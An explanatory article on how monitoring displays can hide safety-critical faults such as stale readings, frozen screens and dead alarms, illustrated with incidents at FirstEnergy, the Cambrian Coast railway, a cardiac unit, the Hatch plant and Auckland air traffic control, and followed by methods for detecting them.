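# How monitoring interfaces should signal safety-critical faults that would otherwise go unannounced

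## What an unannounced fault is and how a display hides it

A monitoring interface is the set of screens, lights and sounds a person uses to follow something they cannot observe directly, such as the pressure in a reactor or the pulse of a patient down the corridor. The operator is whoever relies on the interface to decide when to act, such as a nurse or an engineer. When an interface breaks, the fault is often obvious because the screen goes black or a buzzer sounds. An unannounced fault, or silent fault, produces no message, sound or visible change meant to alert the operator. The operator can miss it because the screen still shows plausible numbers, some of which are no longer correct.

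Nuclear engineers have studied the problem closely because a control room crew sees almost nothing of the plant except through instruments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and its *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) brings together experiments, failure analyses and operating history on how faulty instruments affect crews.

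A pharmacy's cold room, a much smaller system, is enough to define the terms. It has to stay between 2 and 8 °C to keep its vaccines usable. A controller reads a thermometer, switches the cooler on and off, and sends the temperature to a server by radio every minute. A screen at the front desk shows the night pharmacist "5.0 °C". At two in the morning the radio link drops, but the screen still shows 5.0 °C.

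### From the sensor to the operator

The reading passes through seven links, and a fault can enter at any of them. The sensor turns temperature into an electrical signal, and the controller turns the signal into a number. The network carries the number to the server, which stores the latest value. Alarm software compares that value with its limits, the screen displays it, and a person reads it and decides whether to act. The NRC describes the same path in a power station, where the crew at the end has to notice a change, work out what it means, plan a response and carry it out.

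| Link | Fault | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The probe sticks at 5.0 °C | 5.0 °C, with a fresh time beside it |
| Controller | Its program halts and the radio repeats the last number | 5.0 °C, arriving on schedule |
| Network | The radio link drops | 5.0 °C, the last value to get through |
| Server | The program that stores new values stops | 5.0 °C on every screen in the building |
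| Alarm software | It stops comparing values with limits | The true temperature, 9 °C and rising, and no buzzer |
| Screen | It stops redrawing | The whole page as it stood at 2 a.m. |
| Person | The pharmacist is busy elsewhere | Nothing, though the screen is right |

Five of the seven faults leave the same 5.0 °C on the screen, so the pharmacist cannot tell whether a link has failed or which one.

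Whether a fault in a real system reaches the operator depends on details that few people examine. The NRC analysts took a single valve controller from the system that feeds water to a reactor's steam generators, assumed 22 faults in its inputs and outputs, and traced the effects of each one to the control room. Eight produced no indication anywhere. Five others disabled automatic control of the valve, so the crew had to take over by hand. In all five, the panels showed some evidence of the trouble, but no alarm drew attention to it, and the analysts expected time to pass before anyone looked. This was a paper exercise on one controller in one plant, so the proportions should not be applied to other systems. It does show that even carefully designed equipment with a good deal of self-checking can contain silent faults.

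### The forms it takes

A stale reading is a value that the screen still presents as current although no new measurement has arrived within the expected time. The rest of the page, including the clock, keeps updating. A frozen display is a screen that has stopped redrawing, whether or not fresh data still reach it. Everything on it is old, though the server may still hold the correct temperature. The NRC warns that a digital processor can lock up after a power interruption, a voltage change or a wrong keystroke, and that the display may have stopped at a reading inside the normal range.

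When alarm software stops, the numbers on the display can still be live and correct, but the software no longer compares them with their limits. One reactor crew worked for more than an hour with a dead alarm panel before an operator noticed that a printer had logged an alarm and the panel had not lit.

A screen can also show a commanded state as the actual one. The desk display shows "cooler on" because the controller sent the command to switch it on, and it still shows this after the relay burns out. Readback fixes this by displaying the state reported by the controlled device instead of the command sent to it. Readback can still be wrong if the sensor fails, as the crew of Dresden Unit 2 found when a failed position sensor showed an open relief valve as closed.

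A sensor stuck at a plausible value is harder to catch than one that fails outright. A dead probe that reads −50 °C is obviously wrong, so someone checks it. The NRC works through the possible cases for the water level in a pressurizer, the vessel that keeps reactor coolant under pressure. If the level sensor sticks in its normal range, the crew has correct information until the actual level falls out of that range. Months of correct readings therefore do not show that the sensor is working.

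A check may also never have been connected to what it is meant to monitor. Suppose the installer of the cold room sets the high-temperature alarm on a spare input that always reads zero. The alarm appears in the list with a limit, but it can never sound. Nothing has broken, so diagnostics have no failure event to detect. Self-tests alone do not solve this problem because, as the NRC points out, a diagnostic feature may detect only the failures its designers built it to find.

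### Why software holds the last value

Displays often keep showing an old reading without anyone having decided that they should. The program stores each reading in memory until a new one overwrites it, so if readings stop arriving, the screen continues to show the last one. Any other behaviour takes extra code to measure the reading's age and change its appearance.

There are also good reasons to hold a value on purpose. Radio links often drop for a second or two, and a screen that went blank each time would be frustrating to use. Later calculations need a number, and zero may be worse than the last reading. An engineer who has lost contact with a substation still wants to know its state when contact was lost. Schneider Electric, which makes control equipment, notes on a support page that some industries, including power, require the screen to show the last good value instead of an error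 code when communication fails.

A held value looks exactly like a reading from a steady process, so it is hardest to notice where control is best. If the cooler keeps the room within a twentieth of a degree of 5 °C, the screen shows 5.0 °C for hours when everything is working, and it shows the same value for hours after the link drops.

When a reading stops updating, OPC UA, a common standard for passing readings between industrial programs, keeps the old value and attaches a warning to it. Every value carries a grade of good, uncertain or bad. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* defines one "uncertain" code for a value whose source has stopped communicating and another for a value that something used to update but no longer does. *7.11.5 StatusCode assigned to a value* requires the receiving program to at least check the grade before using the value.

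Time stamps do not reliably show whether a value is current. When communication has failed, the server's time stamp records the last check of the link, and the time the value was last known to be true is lost. A screen that prints this stamp next to the number can show 5.0 °C at 04:31 when the last measurement came in at 02:00. The source's time stamp can instead make a current value look out of date. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, it should give the time of the last change in the value or its status, so if a room has stayed at 5.0 °C since midnight, the stamp may be hours old even though nothing is wrong.

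A display can hide a fault by showing a reading without its quality grade. In GE's monitoring software, an engineer can tick an option that keeps a reading available after it would otherwise have dropped out. A separate attribute is then 1 if the value is stale and 0 if it is "not known to be stale", which doesn't guarantee that it is fresh. If the screen's designer doesn't use that attribute, the operator sees only the number. Zahradnik (2021), in the forum thread *Usage of BAD OPCQualityCode*, suggested that programs in the field don't reliably support the "last known value" mark from an older OPC standard, though this is only one practitioner's remark. Inductive Automation's *Tag Quality and Overlays* describes a safer arrangement, in which screen components lay a visible mark over data that are not good and a calculated value usually takes the worst grade among its inputs.

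Holding the last known value becomes more serious when automatic protection depends on it. In 2005, engineers at the Palo Verde plant found that a software problem would have caused the computers protecting the reactor core to keep using the last known value after a failure, when they should have triggered a shutdown.

### When silence means that all is well

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, the American and international standards for industrial alarm systems, define "alarm" narrowly. *Alarm Management*, a page from the safety consultancy exida, explains that an alarm is a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator, rather than an engineer or a manager, to a problem that requires a timely response. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* adds that there should be no alarm if the operator doesn't need to do anything. A status indication is information for reference that requires no immediate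 response. In the cold room, the buzzer that sounds at 8 °C is an alarm, and the words "door closed" are a status indication. A line in the server's log recording the lost link is neither of these to the pharmacist, who will never open the log, so the fault is recorded but still unannounced.

Because alarms sound only when something is wrong, operators learn to take silence as a sign that the plant is healthy. BSI's *BS EN 62682* (2015) treats the alarm system as everything from the measurement through the logic to the screen or annunciator panel (a board of labelled warning lights). A break anywhere along that path produces the same silence as a healthy plant.

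How reliably a silent alarm indicates a working cooler depends on whether one fault can disable both, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the cooler fails on one night in 100, the alarm is dead on one night in 100 for unrelated reasons, and a working alarm never misses a failure. The cooler has then failed on about one silent night in 9,900. Now suppose that half the cooler failures come from a tripped circuit breaker that also cuts power to the alarm. The cooler has then failed on about one silent night in 200, which is roughly fifty times as often, and the pharmacist hears nothing in either case.

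The shared breaker is an example of common-cause failure because one fault disables both a function and the means of noticing its loss. A review of 322 digital events at nuclear plants (Geddes et al., 2008, cited by the NRC) found that ordinary plant systems were more exposed to common-cause failure than safety systems, partly because the ordinary systems share resources such as power supplies.

A fault with no alarm is a miss. Adding alarms until every fault triggers one also produces false alarms, which lower the positive predictive value, the share of alarms caused by a real fault. In the extreme case, this causes an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can assess them. Another approach is to have the equipment send a heartbeat, a message at fixed intervals, so that silence shows that the sender or the communication path has failed. A watchdog, an independent component,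 raises an alarm or forces a safe state when an expected heartbeat does not arrive.

### Faults in the process and faults in the monitoring

The pharmacist would move the vaccines if the cooler broke (a fault in the monitored process), but would walk to the cold room with a hand thermometer if the link dropped (a fault in the monitoring). The two faults can be hard to tell apart on a screen.

Reising and Sanderson, whose work the NRC summarizes, give the example of a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out. To save a sensor, the designer measures only the level and the outflow, and calculates the inflow from how fast the level changes. If the level sensor drifts upward, the screen shows the level rising and the inflow exceeding the outflow, as it would if the tank were filling, but neither is happening. With a third sensor on the inlet, the screen would show a rising level and equal flows,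 which cannot both be right. The two researchers also tested 44 students on a simulated pasteurizer with faults of both kinds. In three of the four groups, fewer than 50 percent of diagnoses were correct. The fourth group, which did better, had a graphical display fed by the full set of sensors.

The NRC cautions that results from students running a simplified plant are weak evidence about professionals. But two professional crews in a simulator at Norway's Halden Reactor Project also failed to notice missing or false indications in some accident scenarios. In most of the scenarios where they did notice, confusion slowed them down.

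Many monitoring faults are less serious than process faults, and maintenance staff fix them as routine work. Others cause harm indirectly, by leading operators to take the wrong action. One of the 22 faults in the valve controller drove the displayed water level of a steam generator to zero. The controller did not use that signal, so the fault alone would not have disturbed the plant. A crew that believed the display might have pumped in more water until the real level tripped the reactor, though the NRC thought this unlikely because other instruments would have contradicted the reading. At a chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating the screens. Operators drove valves to their limits while waiting for a response to appear, which worsened the upset until the unit shut down.

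The other harm is lost time. Time available is the interval between the start of a fault and the last moment at which a response still prevents harm. IEC (2022), the current edition of the international alarm standard, has a clause on the related idea of "allowable response time". If the cooler stops and the room warms by 2 °C an hour, it goes from 5 to 8 °C in 90 minutes. Moving the vaccines to a second refrigerator takes 30 minutes, so the time available is an hour. Once moved, the vaccines are in a safe state, a condition in which the fault can do no harm. Running the cooler at full power would not achieve a safe state, because freezing also ruins many vaccines. The dropped link has no deadline of its own, but if the cooler stops while the link is down, the screen will still read 5.0 °C as the hour passes.

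## Five failures that operators were not told about

A failed monitoring system does no damage until something else goes wrong. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at 14:14. At 15:05 a major transmission line failed, and the control room did not notice. An hour later, failures were spreading out of the state in one of the largest blackouts in North American history.

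The other four cases come from a railway in Wales, a hospital's heart unit, a nuclear power plant in Georgia and the centre in Auckland that controls flights over much of the South Pacific. The Auckland case differs from the others because the screen failed visibly and the controllers reacted at once, but the same failure also left a second fault that nobody could see.

### The alarm software in Ohio

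FirstEnergy's operators monitored the grid through an energy management system, a group of servers that collected readings, displayed them and raised alarms. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, investigated the blackout and reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that the alarm program had got stuck repeating the same steps in an infinite loop. The displays still worked, and an operator who looked up a particular line could have seen whether it was in service, but the operators relied on alarms to know when to look.

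On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed over the next hour and a half. None did, and NERC faults the operators for not noticing.

The computer support staff learned of trouble at 14:54, when a second server failed. They knew that everything running on that server had stopped, but not that the alarm program had locked up 40 minutes earlier for a separate reason. Restarting the servers did not bring the alarms back, but the staff did not check this properly and said nothing to the operators.

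At 15:05 the 345-kilovolt Chamberlin–Harding line came too close to a tree and tripped (switched itself off). Two more 345-kilovolt lines then tripped because of trees. Smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron began to fail in turn, and at 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis–Star, overloaded and tripped. NERC concluded that the equipment in place could hardly have stopped the collapse after that. The operators began to suspect the alarm software more than 90 minutes after it had stopped, which left them at most 22 minutes before Sammis–Star tripped.

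NERC gave five reasons why the operators did not know what was happening on their own grid.

| NERC's cause | What was missing | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Any means of detecting that the alarm program had failed | Support staff could have learned of the lock-up before 14:54 |
| 1b | Word from support staff to operators, and a procedure for passing it on | Operators could have found the 15:05 line failure on the working displays and warned their neighbours |
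| 1c | A full test of the system after the restart | Support staff could have found the dead alarm program by 15:08 |
| 1d | Another overview of the grid, such as a wall map that changes as lines go out of service | Operators could have seen lines fail without any alarm |
| 1e | Regular contingency analysis, a calculation of what would overload if one more line or generator failed | A run every 5 to 15 minutes would have shown the danger after 15:05 |

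Correcting only 1b and 1c would have helped late, because support staff could not pass on a failure they did not know about. NERC points out that even with perfect communication and testing, the alarm program would have been down for 40 minutes without anyone knowing. A regular automatic check on the program could have closed that gap. The wall map and the contingency analysis would have shown operators the state of the grid whether or not the alarms were running. After the 15:05 failure, for example, the loss of one nuclear unit would have pushed at least one line past its emergency limit, but nobody at FirstEnergy had run the calculation that would have shown this.

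NERC writes that the missing information would have given operators the opportunity to find the failed line and consider what to do. They would still have had to look, see the danger and act in time. NERC also expected that operators would have paid more attention to information from neighbouring grids if they had known their alarms had failed.

The silent alarms could not have caused the blackout by themselves. NERC counted something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, and one of the causes was that FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. If the trees had been cut back, those three lines would have been extremely unlikely to trip within half an hour of each other on a calm day. NERC did not think that cutting the trees would have made the area safe, because voltages around Cleveland were already so low that losing a nuclear unit could have caused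 a different collapse.

MISO, which coordinated the grid across the Midwest, was also watching. Its tool for following important lines in its area took the list of failed lines from a database not designed for live use. With current data, the tool would have shown a coming overload as early as 15:10. A second MISO tool, which calculates the state of the grid from measurements, had stopped producing valid results after lines elsewhere tripped at 12:12 and 14:02. FirstEnergy had no alarms, and MISO, which might have phoned to warn the company, was working from stale readings.

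### Speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line

FirstEnergy's operators had silence to go on. Signallers in Wales had a screen that positively confirmed, in green, something that was untrue.

The Cambrian Coast line has no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre, in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. A screen in the cab shows the driver the limit, and equipment on the train supervises it. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

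Signallers entered these restrictions through a separate server called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre. The centre kept them in memory that was erased at every restart. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. After each restart, GEST had to send the restrictions again. Before letting trains run, signallers compared the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list and clicked a button to unlock the system.

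Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted because a train had requested a stretch of track that was by then assigned to another train. The GEST screen showed every restriction with a green flag, and the unlock button became available. At about 23:19 the signallers allowed trains to run again, although the radio block centre held no temporary restrictions.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated using a replica that the supplier, Ansaldo STS, built in a French laboratory. An appendix to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes the GEST program, which consisted of several threads (parts of a program that run side by side). One thread exchanged messages with the signallers' screen and another with the radio block centre. A third, the Operation thread, passed data between these two and checked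 that the radio block centre held what the signallers had entered.

The two outer threads each sent a heartbeat every half second, and a watchdog raised an alarm if either link failed. Nothing monitored the Operation thread. When the engineers stopped it on the replica, the outer threads kept exchanging heartbeats, so both links appeared healthy while no new information passed between them. The Operation thread was supposed to send only changes to the screen, so once it stopped, the screen received none and kept the green flags from before the restart.

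The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. GEST stored each restriction in two forms, one in kilometres and the other as a distance from a transponder on the track, and gave both the same identity. If the identities no longer matched when the server read them back, the thread stopped. RAIB could not confirm this cause because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while trying to get trains running again. The restrictions had loaded correctly after a restart on 27 September, so the thread must have stopped within the next three weeks. Until the next restart, trains kept receiving the right limits from the radio block centre's memory.

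There were signs of the failure, but not where signallers would see or understand them. On the replica, an "unknown exception" message appeared briefly on a screen inside the server's cabinet, in a room where nobody normally works. Neither the manual nor the staff's training mentioned it. The flags also return differently. In a normal restart they turn red, disappear and return one at a time in green, but with the thread stopped they all return together. Signallers had no duty to watch this happen. If a signaller had tried to change a restriction, an error message would have appeared, but an automatic reload gave them no reason to try.

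Passenger trains started at 07:17 the next morning. The first three drivers over the affected line reported nothing. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the information on his screen. A technician then found that no train was receiving temporary speed restrictions, though nobody had been hurt.

Nearly 11 hours had passed since the restart, though no trains ran for most of that time. Drivers receive weekly notices listing temporary restrictions, and this one had been in place since 2014, so all four could have noticed that it was missing. RAIB thought that railway staff might rely on the speeds shown in the cab over what they remembered from the notices. The technician's attempts to reload the restrictions failed, and during one test the flags were green even though the test train received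 none of them. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

The signallers' check was part of the safety design. European rules required the highest of four safety levels, and GEST met only the second lowest, so Ansaldo relied on signallers to confirm that the right data had loaded. The check could work only if the data reached the screen by a different route from the one that carried the restrictions to the radio block centre. But the Operation thread handled both, so when it failed, the system lost the restrictions and the evidence that they were missing. This is a common-cause failure, and RAIB found that the written requirements had never specified separate routes.

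Engineers had already removed the weakness on a French high-speed line that used a related version of GEST. They moved the restrictions into permanent memory because track maintenance staff entered them there, and the designers did not want signallers to depend on those staff for a check after every restart. Ansaldo thought this unnecessary in Wales because signallers could look at the screen. RAIB concluded that either a separate data route or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident.

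### Missing recordings in a heart unit

On 18 January 2026, staff in a heart intensive care unit discovered a fault in their monitoring because they wanted to look back at some data. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes the case from a report in a national incident database.

The unit's central surveillance system lets staff follow several patients from one place and stores their readings for later review. It lost contact with its server at about 11:00 and again at about 13:00. During both interruptions, live readings were unavailable and the system stored nothing. The system did not alert staff to the lost connection or the missing data. They found the problem when they tried to review the recordings at 16:00, about five hours after the first interruption.

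A staff member with extra training on the system followed the instructions for restarting it. The restart command had no effect, then the screen froze, and the hospital's IT department had to restart the main computer. No alarm was necessary to reveal these faults, because someone at the controls could see that nothing was responding.

Jabin found no confirmed harm to patients, but the missing recordings are part of what an investigator would need to find out whether a patient had an untreated dangerous heart rhythm. Central monitoring supplements bedside observation, so staff may still have been watching the patients. The incident report does not give the length of either interruption, which makes the risk hard to judge.

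Jabin classified the incident with five frameworks for analysing safety problems, and all five pointed to the system and the organisation rather than a mistake by front-line staff. This agreement adds little because Jabin applied them all to the same short narrative. The more important finding is that the system could lose its server without alerting anyone. Jabin recommends an automatic alert for a lost connection. At 11:00, such an alert would have sent staff back to the bedside monitors and might have led to a repair before the second interruption.

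### One minute at the Hatch nuclear plant

The Welsh signallers had all night to discover their fault, but operators at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia had about a minute after the valves first moved.

On 23 April 2026, Unit 1 was running at full power when the valves controlling steam flow into its turbine began to close. With less steam leaving, pressure in the reactor rose, and at 14:08 the reactor shut down automatically. According to the plant's first account, given that afternoon and recorded in NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026), the valves had closed slowly, over about one minute, for an unknown reason. The notice mentions no trouble with screens or networks.

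In *When digital communications became safety-critical*, Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, and Dominic Iadonisi offer an explanation, citing an NRC inspection report dated 16 July 2026. They write that about 40 minutes before the shutdown, plant staff replaced a failed network switch, a device that passes messages between computers, in the turbine's control system. The replacement had a feature called Rapid Spanning Tree Protocol turned off and did not appear to have been adequately tested.

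Networks often have spare cables so that messages can take another route if a cable breaks. The spare routes form loops, and some messages can circle a loop indefinitely, multiplying as each switch copies them. The protocol prevents this by blocking a link in each loop until the network needs it. Without that protection, repeated messages overwhelmed the turbine's controllers, and the valves closed.

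The flood also reached the equipment that should have shown operators what was happening. Control room staff reported slow or frozen turbine screens, controller faults and communication failures, according to Weiss and Iadonisi. Weiss and Iadonisi say that operators did not learn of the closing valves and rising pressure early enough to intervene before the automatic shutdown. On their account, one badly configured switch both disturbed the turbine and degraded the operators' screens and alarms.

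The NRC notice supports the account of the valves, the pressure and the shutdown. The rest depends on the article, which does not make clear whether its statement about the operators' awareness comes from the inspectors or is its own. The article also does not give the time when the screens began to slow down. The crew had a long warning that they could not trust their turbine displays if the screens were already freezing half an hour before the valves moved, but almost no warning if the screens and valves failed together. In either case, the network trouble was visible to some degree, but its effect on the valves went unannounced.

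Weiss and Iadonisi argue for sensors that send readings to operators without using the affected network. Such a sensor could have shown the pressure rising, but it probably would not have changed the outcome, since the crew would have had to notice the reading, work out the cause and respond within the minute. The reactor reached a safe state because its automatic protection still worked and did not need an operator to read a turbine screen.

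### A grey screen in Auckland

Air traffic controllers in Auckland knew immediately that something had broken. On the afternoon of 16 August 2025, they were handling an area almost four times the size of Australia from a single workstation, as they usually do when traffic is light. At 04:24 UTC, with more flights due across the Tasman Sea, they began moving the Tasman sector to a second workstation. The change should have taken five to ten seconds. Instead, the left-hand screen at both workstations went grey and the mouse cursor disappeared.

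Controllers use that screen to enter data and manage flights, so they could hardly overlook its loss. The right-hand screens still showed aircraft positions, but they gave the wrong control status for some flights. Two technicians on site came straight over. They tried to combine all the traffic on a spare workstation, but it displayed a warning that sector information was unavailable. At 04:27 the controllers started the checklist for moving to their reserve system, which they were using by 04:33.

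Some flights still had the wrong status there. Airways Corporation of New Zealand's *Oceanic Control System Issue Investigation Report* (2025) explains why. The central flight data server had divided the airspace, assigned flights to the new Tasman sector, and copied those assignments to another server that stores data for the reserve system. But the workstations had not finished their part of the change, so the controllers and technicians concluded that the division had failed and that they still had one sector.

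The controllers' checklist required them to set up the reserve system with the same sectors as the main one. They set up a single sector, which was the right choice given what they could see. The reserve system then loaded flights that belonged to a Tasman sector it did not have. These flights appeared in blue instead of white, and the system rejected the controllers' commands to take control of them. The main and reserve systems ran on separate equipment, but the stored data carried the mismatch from one to the other.

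The controllers could see that the colours were wrong, but not why. They phoned air traffic control in Brisbane to ask about three aircraft and learned that Brisbane had received the flight details for only one. About 11 minutes after the screens went grey, they decided to keep departing flights in domestic airspace, where radar and a different control system were still working. Seven aircraft already in the air were warned to expect a delay. Five of them had to circle, and three of those returned to New Zealand airports because they did not have enough fuel to wait. Four more flights stayed on the ground. The company says that controllers kept all aircraft safely separated throughout, including the 25 already over the ocean.

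The failure was much less obvious outside the room. The duty manager in Christchurch heard about the move to the reserve system at 04:30 and took it for a routine transfer. When Air New Zealand called at 04:47, the manager said the system should be fully working soon. The airline warned that its aircraft could circle for only about 30 minutes. The manager did not learn about the trouble on the reserve system until 04:58, after phoning Auckland. Technicians restarted the main system, and full service returned at 05:22, nearly an hour after the first fault.

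The software team still had not found the cause by the next morning, so it went back to an earlier version of the software. The team later traced the grey screens to a timing defect that had been in the program for around 20 years. Changing the sectors makes the program delete and rebuild parts of its display. A message from an aircraft arrived during that process, and the program tried to use memory that was no longer valid. The team could not reproduce the failure but worked out the sequence from a record of the program's memory.

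A second software update now makes the reserve system recalculate the sectors when it loads stored flights, which removes the mismatch rather than alerting controllers to it. On the day of the failure, a message comparing the sectors in the stored data with those on the reserve system would have shown the controllers what they were missing.

Airways Corporation of New Zealand investigated its own staff and systems, so its conclusion that the staff took the most appropriate course deserves some caution. Its account of the information they had is more persuasive because it includes the company's own failures, such as a checklist with no instructions for a reserve system that did not work properly.

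### How the faults came to light

People noticed these faults fastest when they were trying to use the part that had failed. The Auckland controllers lost the screen they were working on. Hospital staff found the gaps when they asked for recordings, and a Welsh signaller would have seen an error when trying to change a speed restriction. FirstEnergy's operators were only waiting for alarms, so they had nothing to prompt them to notice the fault.

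Five cases cannot show how common this pattern is. Investigators write reports about faults that somebody eventually noticed, usually because the consequences were serious or could have been. If a fault started and cleared without anyone noticing, there would be no report of it.

The delays also can't be compared by length alone. The Welsh fault lasted nearly 11 hours after the restart, but trains ran without their restrictions for less than three hours before a driver reported it. At Hatch, a one-minute delay used up all the time the operators had.

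| Case | Unannounced fault | What operators saw | What revealed it | Delay | What would have announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Alarm program locked up | Working displays and no new alarms | Operators' own suspicion | More than 90 minutes | A regular automatic check on the alarm program |
| Cambrian Coast line, 2017 | Speed restrictions missing after a restart | Green flags for every restriction | A driver's report after passing a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h | Nearly 11 hours after the restart | A monitor on the Operation thread, or a separate data route to the screen |
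| Heart intensive care unit, 2026 | Lost connection to the server | No alert about the missing data | A search for stored recordings | About 5 hours and 3 hours for the two losses | An alert for a lost server connection |
| Hatch, 2026 | Turbine valves closing | Slow or frozen turbine screens, according to Weiss and Iadonisi | Unclear; the automatic shutdown came before operators could intervene | About a minute from first valve movement to shutdown | A pressure reading that did not depend on the turbine network |
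| Auckland, 2025 | Sector change completed on the server but not at the workstations | Grey screens at once, then flights in the wrong colour | Analysis after the event | Grey screens: none. Sector mismatch: not understood during the disruption | A comparison of the stored sectors with those on the reserve system |

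## Detecting stale readings, frozen screens and dead alarms

Software cannot distinguish a stale reading of 5.0 °C from a steady temperature using the temperature values alone. It also needs a value that should change on schedule, such as a time or a count, and a separate component that reacts when that value doesn't change. Most detection methods work this way, but they differ in which parts of the path from sensor to screen must be working for the change to appear.

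### The age and quality of a reading

The simplest method is an age limit. The measuring device timestamps each reading, and every later program passes the timestamp on unchanged. At each redraw, the screen marks the reading as stale if its timestamp is older than the limit. The cold room sends a reading every minute, so a limit of three and a half minutes allows for two lost messages and some delay.

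An age limit catches a dropped link or a server that has stopped storing new values. It fails if a program along the way replaces the measurement time with a time of its own. It also requires the controller's and receiver's clocks to agree. If the controller's clock runs ten minutes slow, every reading looks stale on arrival. If it runs ten minutes fast, a stale reading passes as current for an extra ten minutes, so a measurement time in the future should count as a fault. If the controller numbers its measurements, the receiver can avoid comparing clocks by using its own to time how long ago the number last went up. This also works when the source's timestamp records only the last change in value, as it can under OPC UA.

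A reading can have a fresh timestamp even when the sensor is stuck, because the timestamp shows only when the controller took the sample. If a probe sticks at 5.0 °C, a controller that samples it every minute will keep recording 5.0 °C with the correct current time, even though the probe no longer responds to temperature.

Quality flags, such as OPC UA's grades, can record a fault only if some component has detected it. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), written for companies that run the power grid, lists data that might deserve a warning, including values outside a set range, values not updated within a set time and manually entered values that replace measured ones. A range check would catch a dead probe reading −50 °C. But if the program that should set the flag to "bad" has stopped, its last "good" flag stays beside the old reading. The receiving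 program should therefore apply its own age limit regardless of the flag.

Graphs need the same care as single numbers. The ACORN project is replacing the control system for the particle accelerators at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory. In *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*, Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025) note that the existing system often draws new readings over old ones, with little to show when each one arrived. They suggest showing each reading's age on the plot.

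### Heartbeats that follow the data

A heartbeat tests only the parts it passes through. If the cold room's controller sent a heartbeat straight to the desk computer, the heartbeat would keep arriving after the server had stopped storing temperatures. On the Cambrian line, a program thread stopped while the heartbeats on both sides of it continued.

A useful heartbeat takes the same route as the readings. After each measurement, the controller adds one to a counter and puts the count in the same queue as the temperature. The same server program stores both. The alarm software reads the count and passes it on only after comparing the temperature with its limits. The screen program displays the count, and a watchdog at the far end checks that it keeps rising. If each stage also logs the latest count, a technician can find the break quickly. For example, if the server has reached 4,812 and the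 alarm software is still at 4,630, the fault lies between them.

A program should send its heartbeat only after it finishes the work the heartbeat is meant to confirm. If a separate timer sends the heartbeat, it continues after the main program hangs. A program stuck in an infinite loop can also keep sending heartbeats if the loop includes the send instruction. Some watchdogs treat heartbeats that arrive too quickly as a fault, which catches some runaway loops.

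Even a well-placed heartbeat does not check whether the readings are right. *Embedded real-time monitoring using SystemC in IMA network* (2017) describes a monitor for aircraft networks that compares the timing of messages with the schedule, and compares each value with the one before to see whether the change is physically possible. In the cold room, the second check would reject a jump from 5 to 40 °C in a minute, but it would accept a stuck probe indefinitely because an unchanging reading never exceeds a limit on how fast the temperature can change. The work used a simulated part of an aircraft system, so it does not show how well the method performs in flight.

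A heartbeat for a whole link can also miss the loss of one reading. If someone misconfigures one sensor out of 500, the heartbeat count still rises and the other readings still arrive. Each important reading therefore also needs its own age limit.

### Frozen screens

Designers often put a clock or a spinning symbol in the corner of a page to show that it is live. Both rely only on the desk computer's own clock and graphics, so they can keep moving after new readings stop arriving. A spinner can turn all night above a temperature last updated at 2 a.m. It can also keep turning when the temperature display itself has frozen, because separate programs may draw the two.

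The moving element should come from the data. A label such as "measured 40 seconds ago" keeps counting up when readings stop and stands still when the page freezes. The operator may not notice that the label has stopped, so important displays also need an automatic check from outside the program that draws them.

*Cross-platform graphics subsystem for an ARINC 653-compatible real-time operating system* (2021) describes a way to detect frozen applications on aircraft displays. Each application resets a watchdog timer when it finishes drawing a frame (one full picture). If the timer runs out, the system calls a health monitor. The program that assembles the final display keeps an application's last frame on the screen when no new one is ready, which would hide a freeze. It therefore visibly disconnects an application if it receives nothing from it within a set time. A separate process makes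 this check, so a frozen application does not have to report its own failure. The check still misses an application that keeps drawing frames on time but with old numbers.

Another approach is to check whether the picture is changing. *A Novel No-reference Video Quality Metric for Evaluating Temporal Jerkiness* (2014), a study of frozen video, starts with a test that subtracts each frame from the one before and treats a difference of zero as a freeze. Frames captured from a real screen can differ slightly even when the displayed image has not changed, so the study recommends a small threshold above zero. In a control room, the test would also wrongly report a healthy page as frozen when nothing in the plant is changing, and such a page may not change for minutes.

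Adding a frame counter solves both problems. The program draws a small patch of light and dark squares that encodes the current frame number, and a separate device reads the patch from the video signal and checks that the number keeps rising. The device needs a light sensor on the glass to detect a failed cable or a monitor that holds its last picture. The number should also depend on the incoming data, because otherwise it could keep rising after the data stops.

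An image checksum can detect a corrupted frame, but it can't detect a repeated one on its own. A checksum is a number calculated from data so that almost any alteration changes it. *Combining Fault Tolerance Techniques and COTS SoC Accelerators for Payload Processing* (2025) describes spacecraft equipment that adds a 16-bit checksum to the end of each image frame passing between two processors. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. If random noise replaced the whole frame, the checksums would still match in about one in 65,536 cases. But an old frame sent again with its old checksum would always match. To detect a frozen picture, the checksum has to cover a frame number, and the receiver has to reject any number it has already seen.

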